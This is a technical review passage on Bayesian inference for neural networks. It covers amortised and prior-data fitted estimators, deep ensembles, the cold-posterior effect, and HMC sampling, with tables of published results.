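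The researchers trained a separate network for each of 36 tasks. For the other 52, they trained 18 networks that could handle several problem sizes. Training each network with six random seeds made 324 models per estimator.

The simulations also included methods that start from scratch on each dataset: direct optimisation of the likelihood, HMC and Langevin sampling. Langevin sampling follows the gradient of the log posterior and adds noise at each step. Each sampler used either one chain (a single random walk) or several chains whose draws were pooled.

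For regression, the error is the squared error of the average prediction across many posterior draws. For classification, each draw votes for its most probable class, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. The table gives results for linear models on tasks with 100 inputs and for neural networks with one hidden layer on tasks with 25 inputs.

| Method | Linear regression, squared error | Nonlinear regression, squared error | Linear classification, accuracy (%) | Nonlinear classification, accuracy (%) |
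|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from the prior | 105.4 | 428.9 | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| Exact posterior | 14.5 | – | – | – |
| Langevin, several chains | 14.5 | 80.2 | 72.6 | 79.4 |
| Langevin, one chain | 23.3 | 132.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| HMC, several chains | 17.0 | 86.4 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| Direct optimisation (MLE) | 25.1 | 96.8 | 70.3 | 78.4 |
| Amortised MLE | 28.1 | 99.0 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| Amortised MAP | 28.1 | 96.9 | 73.4 | 78.3 |
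| Amortised Gaussian, forward KL | 25.5 | 276.2 | 71.6 | 64.9 |
| Amortised Gaussian, reverse KL | 28.5 | 101.8 | 72.5 | 78.5 |
| Amortised Gaussian, both | 28.9 | 95.7 | 72.3 | 78.1 |
| Amortised diffusion, forward KL | 22.9 | 300.4 | 71.9 | 64.3 |

In nonlinear regression, averaging over several Langevin chains gave a squared error 17 per cent lower than direct optimisation did. Most of the amortised posteriors did worse than the amortised MAP, and those trained with forward KL alone did far worse.

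Across all the tasks, the point estimators came first most often, with a roughly even split between the MLE and the MAP. Among the posteriors, the Gaussians came first more often than the flows and diffusion models, although flows and diffusion models can represent more complicated shapes. These counts don't reflect the size of each margin, and some amortised posteriors did beat the point estimates. In a nonlinear regression with 50 inputs, where one network handled several problem sizes, the Gaussian trained with both objectives had a squared error of 267.9, against 285.7 for the MAP and 285.6 for HMC with several chains.

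### Separating averaging from amortisation

In a linear Gaussian model, the exact MAP has the same squared error as the exact posterior average, so the linear regression results don't show an advantage for averaging. The exact posterior has about half the error of the amortised MAP (14.5 versus 28.1), but that gap is amortisation error. The direct optimisation result, 25.1, doesn't isolate the effect of averaging either, because the MLE ignores the prior. The prior is particularly valuable here because many of the datasets had fewer observations than the 101 coefficients.

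The restricted family does not explain the Gaussians' extra error in linear regression either. The best diagonal Gaussian has the same mean as the exact posterior under either direction of KL, and here only the mean affects the averaged prediction. Almost all of the extra error must therefore come from the networks that estimated the Gaussians.

In nonlinear regression, averaging can change the prediction itself. Comparing the error of a single draw with that of the averaged prediction shows how much each method gained from averaging.

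| Posterior, nonlinear regression | Single draw | Average of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 831.6 | 428.9 |
| Amortised Gaussian, forward KL | 680.9 | 276.2 |
| Amortised diffusion, forward KL | 991.8 | 300.4 |
| Amortised Gaussian, reverse KL | 102.3 | 101.8 |
| Langevin, one chain | 132.4 | 132.3 |

Among the Gaussians, the forward-KL fit gains the most from averaging in absolute terms, but only because its individual draws are so poor. The reverse-KL Gaussian is so narrow that averaging over it is almost the same as using a single draw. A single Langevin chain gains nothing from averaging, but pooling several chains cuts the error to 80.2. Most of the benefit therefore comes from combining regions of the posterior that one chain doesn't reach.

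Even the MCMC samplers did not always work. In a two-layer ReLU network with 25 inputs, HMC with several chains had a squared error of 3,826, against 1,703 for direct optimisation, and Langevin sampling gave no result. With tanh units instead, Langevin sampling with several chains had the lowest error, 15.8, against 20.8 for the amortised MAP and 25.5 for direct optimisation.

Amortised point estimates can fail too. In a five-class problem with 25 inputs and two tanh layers, the amortised MAP had an accuracy of 20 per cent, the same as guessing. The amortised MLE reached 40.2 per cent, and Langevin sampling reached 41.2 per cent.

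Mittal and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results of amortised posteriors. Training methods and architectures may need improvement, or the difficulty may be more basic, because an approximation needs more and more flexibility to represent largely redundant peaks. They suggest treating only some of the parameters in a Bayesian way. The forward-KL results support the second explanation for neural networks, but amortised estimators also do badly in linear regression, where the posterior has a single peak.

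### What squared error and accuracy leave out

Neither of these measures depends on the spread of the forecast, which is where averaging should help most. In the linear regression task, the noise variance is 0.25 but the squared error of the best prediction is 14.5, because the data leave the coefficients very uncertain. A plug-in forecast centred on that prediction would have a variance of 0.25 and an expected log loss of about 29 nats. The posterior predictive has the same squared error, but it is wider wherever the coefficients matter more, and its expected log loss is at most about 2.8 nats.

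An approximate posterior with a slightly worse mean could still give a far better probabilistic forecast than a point estimate. It could also give a bad forecast if it is much too narrow, as reverse-KL approximations tend to be. The comparison by Mittal and colleagues supports using amortised point estimates to predict values and classes, but it does not show which method gives the best probabilities.

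### Networks that output the posterior predictive directly

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) predicts outcomes without computing a posterior over parameters. It is trained on datasets simulated from the prior, each with one row's outcome hidden, and its forecast of that outcome is scored by log loss. The posterior predictive minimises the expected loss, as Aitchison proved. Equivalent peaks in the posterior cause no difficulty because the network never has to represent them. The loss also depends on the spread of the forecast.

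In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) measured how close trained PFNs come to that target. PFNs for tables of data usually train on complicated simulated processes with hidden variables, for which nobody can compute the exact answer, so the study used a simpler prior. A network with two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units and standard normal weights turned four features into the probability of one of two classes. The features were either Gaussian or came from the generator used to train TabICL, a leading PFN. The researchers trained versions of TabICL's successor, TabICLv2, from scratch on this prior.

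As a reference, they ran 24 MCMC chains on each task, with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps per chain. Adding chains stopped improving the forecasts after about 12. They compared the two methods on 512 tasks for each hidden-layer width, with between 4 and 4,096 observations.

The MCMC reference had a slightly lower log loss than the PFN. The gap was largest for dataset sizes that were rare in training. The PFN did worse than the reference on small datasets when training covered all sizes equally often, and on large ones when training favoured small datasets.

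The tenth of inputs with the largest amortisation error accounted for 60 to 66 per cent of the total error with 64 observations, and for over 80 per cent with 1,024 or more. These inputs lay near the boundary between the two classes, where the MCMC chains also disagreed most, so it is hard to separate the PFN's error from the MCMC reference's at any one input.

The PFN improved less than MCMC as data accumulated. With 64 observations, its divergence from the reference was 1.7 times that of a single MCMC chain, and with 4,096 it was 5.5 times. With 4,096 observations, the PFN's forecast also fell outside the range of all 24 chains for over a third of inputs. It was still well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched the observed frequencies on average. But calibration is a weak test of closeness to the posterior predictive, because always predicting a class's overall frequency also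 passes it.

In regression, the PFN again came close to the MCMC reference. It did worse mainly on tasks with little noise, where the posterior concentrates quickly, and its forecasts there were wider to compensate for less accurate centres. On some of these tasks with the largest datasets, the PFN predicted better than MCMC, because weighting all the chains equally made the reference forecast too wide. The MCMC average is itself an approximation, so errors in the sampler affect the measured gap.

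### Shared and removable error

When exact answers are unavailable, Hülskamp and colleagues use disagreement between PFNs to estimate part of the amortisation error. For PFNs that differ only in their random seeds and training data, the average amortisation error equals the amortisation error of the averaged forecast plus the averaging gain. Hülskamp and colleagues call the first part shared, because the networks err in the same direction, and the second removable, because averaging the forecasts eliminates it.

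For example, suppose the exact probability of an event is 0.7. If two PFNs forecast 0.6 and 0.8, their average error is 0.025 nats, and averaging the forecasts removes all of it because their mean is 0.7. If they forecast 0.8 and 0.9, their average error is 0.091 nats, and averaging the forecasts removes only 0.019 of it. The remaining 0.072 is error they share.

The error that averaging removes can be measured without the exact answer, because it is the improvement in log loss from averaging the networks' forecasts on data drawn from the prior. Measuring the error that the networks share requires the exact answer, because networks that agree closely may all be right or may all make the same mistake.

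The researchers then tested whether more training removes the disagreement. The error from having too few simulated datasets fell about in inverse proportion to their number, as theory predicts. Disagreement fell quickly at first but flattened beyond roughly 10,000 datasets. Over the larger training sets, the share of predictions on which two small TabICLv2 networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1 to 7.6 per cent.

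Disagreement also fell only slowly as networks grew. Increasing the parameter count from 1.5 million to 9 million cut the share of differing predictions from 7.5 to 5.9 per cent on 30 real classification datasets from TabArena, a benchmark of tabular data. Most of the gain from averaging came from a small share of test cases, probably ones that are rare under the prior. Such cases contribute little to the training loss, so extra training barely improves predictions on them.

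### Deep ensembles and sampling around one solution

A PFN's forecast already averages over hypotheses about the data. Averaging several PFNs instead addresses uncertainty about which network training happened to produce. Simulated data are unlimited, so a posterior over the network's weights would concentrate on the weights with the lowest loss. Hülskamp and colleagues kept some spread by counting the data as a smaller sample of fixed size, and compared three ways of averaging over the resulting posterior.

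Deep ensembles average the predictions of independently trained networks, which usually settle in different regions of weight space. IVON, a variational method, fits a diagonal Gaussian around one solution. A third method starts an MCMC chain at each member of a deep ensemble and samples nearby weights. The table gives the percentage improvement in log predictive density (the negative of the log loss) on the 30 TabArena datasets with up to 1,000 rows available to the network. Each column has its own baseline, and the baseline for the MCMC chains is already a full ensemble.

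| TabICLv2 parameters | Deep ensemble, over its average member | IVON with 64 draws, over its mean weights | MCMC chains, over the deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.10 | 2.48 | 0.27 |
| 2 million | 2.89 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 7.5 million | 2.67 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 9 million | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The ensembles gained 1.7 to 3.1 per cent, and an ensemble of one size did about as well as a single network of the next size up. Sampling around one solution gained less, especially in larger networks. With up to 10,000 rows, more than the networks saw in training, the ensembles still gained 1.8 to 2.8 per cent. But IVON's draws were slightly worse than its mean weights. As in the nonlinear regression with Langevin chains, most of the benefit came from combining separate solutions.

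The gain was smaller but still present in full-size models with 27.5 million parameters. On 170 classification datasets from TALENT, another tabular benchmark, an ensemble of eight improved the log predictive density by 0.8 per cent over its average member. It also beat the best single member, even though the researchers picked that member after seeing the results. In regression, the ensemble beat its average member but not its best, and the averaging guarantee covers only the average member.

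Four members gave about 85 per cent of the benefit of eight. The ensemble of eight needed about three times the computing time of the official TabICLv2 training, but its members could train in parallel and finish in 37 per cent of the elapsed time. On TabArena, the ensemble of eight scored 1552 on a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, while its members scored 1460 to 1514. The official model scored 1575, but the difference between it and the ensemble was within the margin of error.

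### Error when the real tasks differ from the simulated ones

A PFN that trains on simulated tasks will usually meet real ones that follow a different distribution. Hülskamp and colleagues split its excess loss over a forecaster who knows the true process into five terms. Let λ be the share of real tasks that the training prior could have generated. Then

$$\text{excess loss}=\text{coverage}+\lambda\,(\text{amortisation}+\text{context}+\text{transport})+(1-\lambda)\,\text{off-support}$$

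Coverage is the distance from the real tasks to the nearest tasks the prior can generate. Context is the loss due to having a finite dataset, which even the exact posterior predictive incurs. The loss from not knowing θ in the earlier example of a coin flipped once is of this kind.

The transport term is positive if the real tasks are disproportionately ones on which the network does badly, and negative if they are ones on which it does well. The off-support term compares the network with the nearest task in the prior when the real task, or the size of its dataset, lies outside what the prior can generate. It can also be negative, because a network may generalise beyond its training. The training objective controls only the amortisation term. Nobody has yet measured the terms for the mismatch with real tasks.

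The researchers did test one mismatch, a covariate shift, by multiplying the Gaussian features by 1.5, 2 or 3 while leaving the rule linking features to classes unchanged. The exact posterior predictive remains the best forecast under this shift, but for datasets of 64 or more observations, the PFN moved further from the MCMC reference as the features grew. With 4,096 observations, the gap was larger than the reference's own excess loss over a forecaster who knew the true weights. A network trained to imitate the posterior predictive may therefore stop doing so under covariate shift.

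Disagreement was also greater on real datasets outside the range of the training prior. Hülskamp and colleagues measured it as the divergence of the members' forecasts from their average. The median was 0.0043 nats on 38 datasets that exceeded the training range or whose training and test rows differed in kind, compared with 0.0011 on 30 datasets within that range.

### Whether language models forecast like a posterior predictive

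Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, tested whether language models' predictions for sequences of random symbols are closer to the posterior predictive or to a plug-in prediction. They gave Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters sequences of independent symbols and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to the next one. They computed the posterior predictive with the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an observation to each symbol's count, and the plug-in prediction with the MLE, which is each symbol's observed frequency.

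The table shows the KL divergence from the 7-billion-parameter model's forecast to each of these, converted to nats. The divergence is computed with that forecast as the truth, so it measures only distance from the forecast.

| Examples seen | Two symbols: posterior predictive | Two symbols: MLE plug-in | Four symbols: posterior predictive | Four symbols: MLE plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.609 |
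| 16 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| 64 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

After four examples, the model's forecasts were much closer to the posterior predictive than to the MLE. The difference almost vanished by 256 examples, when the two rules give nearly the same forecast. Much of the early difference arises because the MLE gives unseen symbols a probability of zero, which happened in 98 per cent of cases after four examples with four possible symbols. Every method's forecast was mixed with 1 per cent of a uniform forecast to keep the divergences finite. Any forecaster that gives unseen symbols a reasonable probability would do well on that part of the test, so doing well there is only weak evidence that the model averages over hypotheses.

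Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with the rule that adds one to each count, which they treat as a second plug-in. The difference was small and its sign varied. With two symbols, the add-one rule is Laplace's rule of succession, the posterior predictive under a uniform prior, so the test compared two Bayesian averages with different priors.

Linear regression is a stronger test because the posterior predictive and the least-squares plug-in differ only in width there. After four examples with one input, the 7-billion-parameter model's forecast for the next digit was closer to the posterior predictive than to the plug-in in 95 per cent of cases. The variance of the models' forecasts also correlated with the correct variance, at between 0.57 and 0.83 across the model sizes and settings tested. The models therefore widened their forecasts at least partly as averaging requires.

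The symbol results use forecasts averaged over different orders of the same examples. An exact posterior predictive doesn't depend on the order of independent observations, but a language model's forecast does. The expected excess loss of a forecast from a single order equals the excess loss of the averaged forecast plus an averaging gain, just as for a group of PFNs. On questions with 3 to 60 unordered passages of evidence, this gain was 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

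## Neural networks tested on data like their training data

Nobody knows the true distribution or the right prior for real photographs or film reviews, so researchers hold back part of a dataset, train on the rest, and compare methods by their loss on the held-back part. In 2020, tests of this kind seemed to show that averaging over a neural network's posterior was worse than training one network. Later experiments suggested that much of the gap came from how the networks were trained and from errors in approximating the posterior.

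### Cold posteriors

The 2020 result concerned the temperature $T$ of a posterior, which controls how sharp it is:

$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a temperature below 1 gives a cold posterior. Setting $T=1/2$ has the same effect as seeing every observation twice and squaring the prior. After three heads in three flips with a uniform prior, the predicted probability of another head rises from 4/5 at $T=1$ to 7/8 at $T=1/2$ and 31/32 at $T=1/10$. As $T$ approaches 0, the prediction approaches that of the MAP estimate. If the model, the prior and the computation are all correct, no other temperature can have a lower expected log loss than $T=1$.

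Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that researchers had been using cold posteriors for years, often without comment. Of four earlier sampling papers that used them, two had introduced the low temperature by accident.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The model was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, with a standard normal prior on every weight. Posterior samples came from a form of Langevin sampling that used 128 images per update instead of all 50,000, a shortcut called stochastic-gradient MCMC. After 1,500 passes through the data, the final forecast was the average of the forecasts from 27 sampled networks.

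At temperature 1, the averaged forecast classified 88.2 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 92.2 per cent for a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method. Cooling the posterior below $T=0.1$ clearly improved both accuracy and log loss, and the average still beat the single network at $T=0.0001$. A second network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

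The gap between the average and the single network reflects the difference in their priors as well as the averaging. SGD training penalized large weights by an amount equivalent to a prior variance of 0.01 or less, whereas the posterior used a prior variance of 1. Cooling also narrows the prior, because raising a normal prior with variance 1 to the power $1/T$ gives it variance $T$. Wenzel and colleagues therefore repeated the image experiment with several prior variances, and cold posteriors did best with all of them.

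They also tested whether errors in the sampler could explain the result:

- Statistics on how fast the weights moved matched the theory. Only 2 of 132 groups of weights fell outside the 99 per cent range, about as many as chance would produce.
- On small networks with data simulated from the prior, their sampler agreed with HMC, and both did best at $T=1$.
- Cold posteriors won with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images.
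- Extrapolating to infinitely many sampled networks lowered the log loss at $T=1$ only from 0.358 to 0.341, still worse than with a cold posterior.

These checks are good evidence that the sampler moved correctly from step to step, but weaker evidence that it reached all the important regions of a full-size network's posterior, because the comparison with HMC covered only networks with ten units per layer.

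### Sampling with the full dataset

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) without the shortcuts. HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and follows its path over a landscape whose low points are the probable weights. At the end of each path, a random accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulated path. They computed every gradient from the whole training set, and each path on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 steps.

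They ran three chains on 512 specialised processors and kept 240 networks from each. This took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training. To give the network a proper likelihood, they replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, with filter response normalisation. For the same reason, they left out data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images.

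The table gives results on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with every method trained on the same 40,960 images. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC give the same most probable class. For HMC, agreement is measured between one chain and the average of the other two.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64 | 94.01 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC with cyclical steps | 89.63 | 92.67 |
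| Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling | 89.32 | 91.54 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49 | 91.52 |
| Variational Gaussian with independent weights | 86.45 | 88.75 |
| Single network (SGD) | 83.44 | 85.48 |

Averaging over the HMC samples at temperature 1 was 6.2 percentage points more accurate than using a single network. HMC also had the best accuracy and log loss on CIFAR-100 and the IMDB reviews, and usually had the lowest error and log loss on five small regression datasets. Differences in the prior are unlikely to explain the gap, unlike in the 2020 experiments. The SGD penalty corresponded to a prior variance of 1/10, close to the 1/5 that HMC used, and in shorter runs HMC did better than SGD at every prior variance tested.

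HMC's advantage over deep ensembles was much smaller. In an earlier draft, Izmailov and colleagues trained HMC on 40,960 images and the comparison methods on all 50,000. With about a fifth more data, deep ensembles performed on par with HMC.

The individual HMC networks were often overconfident. For some test images, the probability they gave to the correct class swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one sample to the next. If one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, their mean log loss is 2.31 nats, but the loss of their averaged prediction is 0.69. An average of overconfident networks can therefore be well calibrated, but only if the networks disagree about the same images. On corrupted versions of the photographs, averaging no longer made up for the networks' individual errors.

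### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues also used the 2020 study's published code to rerun its sampler with and without augmentation. The table gives results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 (%) | Accuracy at T = 0.1 (%) | Log loss at T = 1 | Log loss at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.46 | 91.12 | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.47 | 89.63 | 0.434 | 0.317 |
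| Batch | no | 86.93 | 85.20 | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.27 | 80.84 | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior helped only when the training data were augmented, and hurt otherwise, whichever normalisation the network used. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test, with less clear results. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, their best cold posterior was 87.8 per cent accurate, against 87.1 per cent at temperature 1, with nearly the same log loss. They concluded that augmentation probably did not account for the effect, partly because their film-review network used no augmentation and still did better with a cold posterior. But when Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code on the reviews with its default settings, accuracy at temperature 1 was 85.5 per cent, compared with the 81 per cent reported in 2020. With HMC on the reviews, $T=1$ had the best accuracy and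 log loss of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10.

Data augmentation makes it unclear how much evidence the training set contains. The 2020 experiments randomly flipped images and shifted them by up to four pixels in each direction, giving 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions of every image. The sampler used a different version on each pass but counted the training set as 50,000 images, so each version carried 1/162 of the weight of a full observation. Counting every version as a separate image would correspond to a temperature of about 0.006. Neither count is right, because the versions of an image are neither independent nor identical.

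Researchers disagree on how to account for data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues consider it reasonable to lower the temperature, since augmentation adds information. Wenzel and colleagues argue that the dataset size should stay at 50,000. In their analysis, the correct likelihood averages the network's probabilities over the augmented versions of an image, whereas standard training averages the logarithms of those probabilities.

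*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) reports that cold posteriors kept their advantage when Nabarro and colleagues (2022) used likelihoods that treat data augmentation in a principled way. The wrong likelihood therefore doesn't seem to be the whole problem, since augmentation can bring out the effect even when the likelihood accounts for it. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that the experimental conditions that produce cold posteriors have been hard to pin down.

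### Curated labels and label noise

The ordinary likelihood may also be wrong for the labels because image benchmarks are carefully curated, as Laurence Aitchison argued in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020). (He is not the John Aitchison who proved the 1975 theorem.) Suppose that three people label each photograph and the curators keep it only if all three agree. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the probability that three independent labellers all choose "cat" is 0.9³, or 0.729, so the log-likelihood of a kept photograph is three times the usual one. With $S$ labellers, the correct likelihood is the usual one raised to the power $S$, which resembles a cold posterior with $T=1/S$.

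On this account, a cold posterior corrects for information that the ordinary likelihood leaves out. Curation should then matter with or without augmentation, because the labels are the same in both cases. In the table above, however, cooling to 0.1 without augmentation made the forecasts worse. This counts against curation as the main cause of the large effect seen in 2020. It doesn't rule out a milder effect from curation, because with three labellers the best temperature would be about 1/3, and the table covers only 1 and 0.1.

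Kapoor and colleagues linked label noise to data augmentation in 2022. A regression model usually has a parameter for the noise, but a standard classification likelihood does not, so it can't express that the labels of benchmarks like CIFAR-10 contain almost no noise. Augmentation softens the likelihood further, and the posterior then gives too much weight to networks that are unsure about reliable training labels. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the likelihood with one that sets the noise level explicitly, and matched or exceeded the results of cold posteriors without lowering the temperature.

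### Underfitting

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold-posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it gives too much weight to networks that fit the data poorly. A short calculation shows why cooling can help in that case. Let $U(\theta)$ be minus the logarithm of likelihood times prior, which is the training loss summed over the dataset plus a penalty on the weights. If $\beta=1/T$, then

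$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathrm E_T[U]=-\mathrm{Var}_T(U)$$

The variance cannot be negative, so cooling always lowers the average penalised training loss $U$ of the sampled networks. If the posterior is Gaussian with $k$ parameters, a sample's $U$ is on average $kT/2$ higher than the MAP estimate's. Ten thousand parameters that the data determine well would add about 5,000 nats at $T=1$, or 0.1 nats per image with 50,000 images. At $T=0.01$ they would add 0.001 nats per image.

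Averaging the forecasts recovers some of this loss, but cooling usually reduces the gain from averaging because it makes the sampled networks more alike. A cold posterior predicts better only when the individual networks improve by more than the gain from averaging shrinks.

Underfitting is consistent with several of the experiments. When Wenzel and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the best temperature fell as depth and width increased. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that each additional parameter determined by the data adds to the loss of a sampled network. Augmentation also makes underfitting more likely, because it gives the network more variants to fit without raising the total weight of the data. Without augmentation, cooling made the test loss worse, as expected if the ordinary posterior already fitted closely enough.

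A posterior could underfit because the prior is too strong, the likelihood is too soft, or the sampler adds too much noise, so underfitting alone does not identify which assumption is wrong.

### Priors

Wenzel and colleagues found evidence that the standard normal prior describes image classifiers badly. When they drew the weights of a ResNet-20 from that prior, a typical network gave high probability to the same few classes for every training image, which nobody would expect of a useful classifier before seeing the data. Rescaling the prior did not remove the effect, though. As they reduced the amount of training data, the average at temperature 1 deteriorated more slowly than the MAP estimate on the images but faster on the reviews.

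HMC was much less sensitive to the prior. On the reviews, Izmailov and colleagues compared a Gaussian prior with a mixture of two Gaussians and a heavier-tailed logistic prior. The log losses were 0.311, 0.317 and 0.304, and the accuracies were between 86.3 and 86.9 per cent.

Fortuin and colleagues reported in 2022 that better-matched priors, including heavy-tailed ones, improved the forecasts from stochastic-gradient MCMC and weakened the cold-posterior effect. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found something similar in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They trained networks to predict the future reward of each action, without data augmentation. Lower temperatures gave better scores on four small video games, including the one on which they had tuned the settings at temperature 1. After ordinary training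 in 18 environments, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak. Switching to a Laplace prior improved the agents.

These agents show that the effect can occur without augmentation, but they are imperfect evidence about forecasting. An agent gathers its own training data, so its score depends on how well it explores as well as how well it predicts. The likelihood was also wrong, since statistical tests rejected the usual assumption that the networks' errors are normally distributed, and also rejected a logistic distribution.

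### Approximations that forecast too widely

HMC takes more computation than most people have, so they usually choose between approximations that need less. Cheng and colleagues tested seven of these on images of handwritten digits, images of clothing and CIFAR-10. Two were variational methods that fit a Gaussian with independent weights. A third, the Laplace approximation, fits a Gaussian around a trained network using the curvature of its loss. The other four trained a group of networks together while pushing apart either their weights or their predictions. The priors were Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t, but the Laplace approximation ran only with those for which the software could calculate the curvature. They ran each method at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, with three random seeds and no data augmentation.

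Within each method, the accuracy curves were nearly the same for all the priors, although the priors have very different tails. The choice of method mattered much more. The variational methods showed a strong cold-posterior effect and performed worst even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation had a good log loss but poor calibration. Ensembles often matched or beat a single trained network, and their performance changed little with temperature, especially when a repulsion term pushed the networks' weights apart.

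Cheng and colleagues fixed the scale of each prior and tested only simple priors on individual weights, so a more carefully designed one might still matter. They also chose training settings by accuracy, which may have disadvantaged methods whose strength is good probabilities. But methods with the same prior differed greatly, which shows that much of the cold-posterior effect in practice comes from approximating the posterior. A better forecast at $T=0.01$ from a variational method is therefore weak evidence against the exact posterior.

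Cheng and colleagues summarise an explanation that Odgers and colleagues offered in 2026. A Gaussian with independent weights can underestimate the uncertainty about each weight while overestimating the uncertainty about the predictions, and cooling partly corrects the predictions. A linear regression can show both errors even when its model and prior are correct.

Suppose a regression has 100 inputs, all equal to 1 in each of 1,000 training observations, and the noise variance and every prior variance are 1. The data determine the sum of the 100 coefficients precisely but barely constrain how that sum is divided among them. In the exact posterior, the individual coefficients are uncertain, but their errors cancel in the sum. The best Gaussian approximation with independent coefficients under reverse KL cannot represent this cancellation.

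| Variance of | Exact posterior | Independent Gaussian, T = 1 | Independent Gaussian, T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction at an input like the training data | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

At a familiar input, the independent Gaussian makes the variance of the prediction 100 times too large. Averaging over this Gaussian gives an expected log loss about 0.002 nats higher than plugging in its mean, even though the model and the prior are right. A temperature of 0.01 restores the correct variance there. At an input where one of the 100 values is 1 and the rest are 0, the exact variance is 0.99. The independent Gaussian's variance is about a thousand times too small there, and cooling shrinks it further. The cold posterior would score better in a test on familiar data, but that test would not detect the added error at inputs like this one.

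Neural networks have many weights that can compensate for one another, as these coefficients do.

### Whether the chains cover the posterior

HMC converges to the exact posterior if it runs forever, but three chains of 240 networks might not come close. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with $\hat R$, a statistic that compares the variation among all the samples with the variation within each chain. It is near 1 if the chains explore the same range and larger if they are stuck in different places. It was very large for some weights, so the chains had not mixed.

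Different weights can give the same forecast, though, and the predictions mixed much better than the weights did. In the earlier draft, Izmailov and colleagues report that $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on the reviews. With a fixed computing budget, two chains did slightly better than one, and a third added almost nothing.

One chain still chose a different class from the average of the other two for 6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, a large share when about 10 per cent of the classifications are wrong. In the much smaller networks that Hülskamp and colleagues sampled, adding chains kept improving the forecasts up to about 12 chains. Even chains that agree may all have missed the same region, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that such a region could hold most of the posterior probability.

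The HMC average beat a single network on held-out data, and that result holds even if the chains did not cover the posterior. It is less certain that the exact posterior would give the same forecast, or that cooling the exact posterior would not help.

In their position paper *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) favour sampling but concede that nobody can guarantee it converges for large networks. They also warn that diagnostics based on predictions can give good scores to chains that all behave alike. They still defend sampling, arguing that it forecasts better than the alternatives. This supports using it in practice but does not show that it reproduces the exact posterior.

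### Sampling in larger networks

Newer samplers start each chain at a separately trained network instead of at random weights. According to Sommer and Rügamer, sampling then takes roughly as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. They collected results from several recent papers, including these three on images. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from one training run and predicts with the resulting single network.

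| Network | Parameters | Images | Comparison method | Its log loss | Log loss with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Imagenette | Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10 | SWA | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Compared with deep ensembles, sampling improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy, which rose from 90 to 91 per cent for the ResNet and stayed at 77 per cent for the transformer. The comparison with SWA is between an average over sampled networks and a single network, so it doesn't show whether sampling would beat an ensemble of the same size. In the one language-model experiment, which sampled 218 million of Llama 3's 8 billion parameters, the loss on English text was higher with sampling (4.40) than with ordinary training (4.20).

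Sommer and Rügamer chose these results to argue for sampling, and Sommer led the study behind the ResNet and transformer figures. The gains over ensembles are also much larger than those Hülskamp and colleagues found in tabular networks, where sampling around the members of an ensemble improved the log loss by less than 0.4 per cent. The benefit evidently varies a lot with the network and the data.

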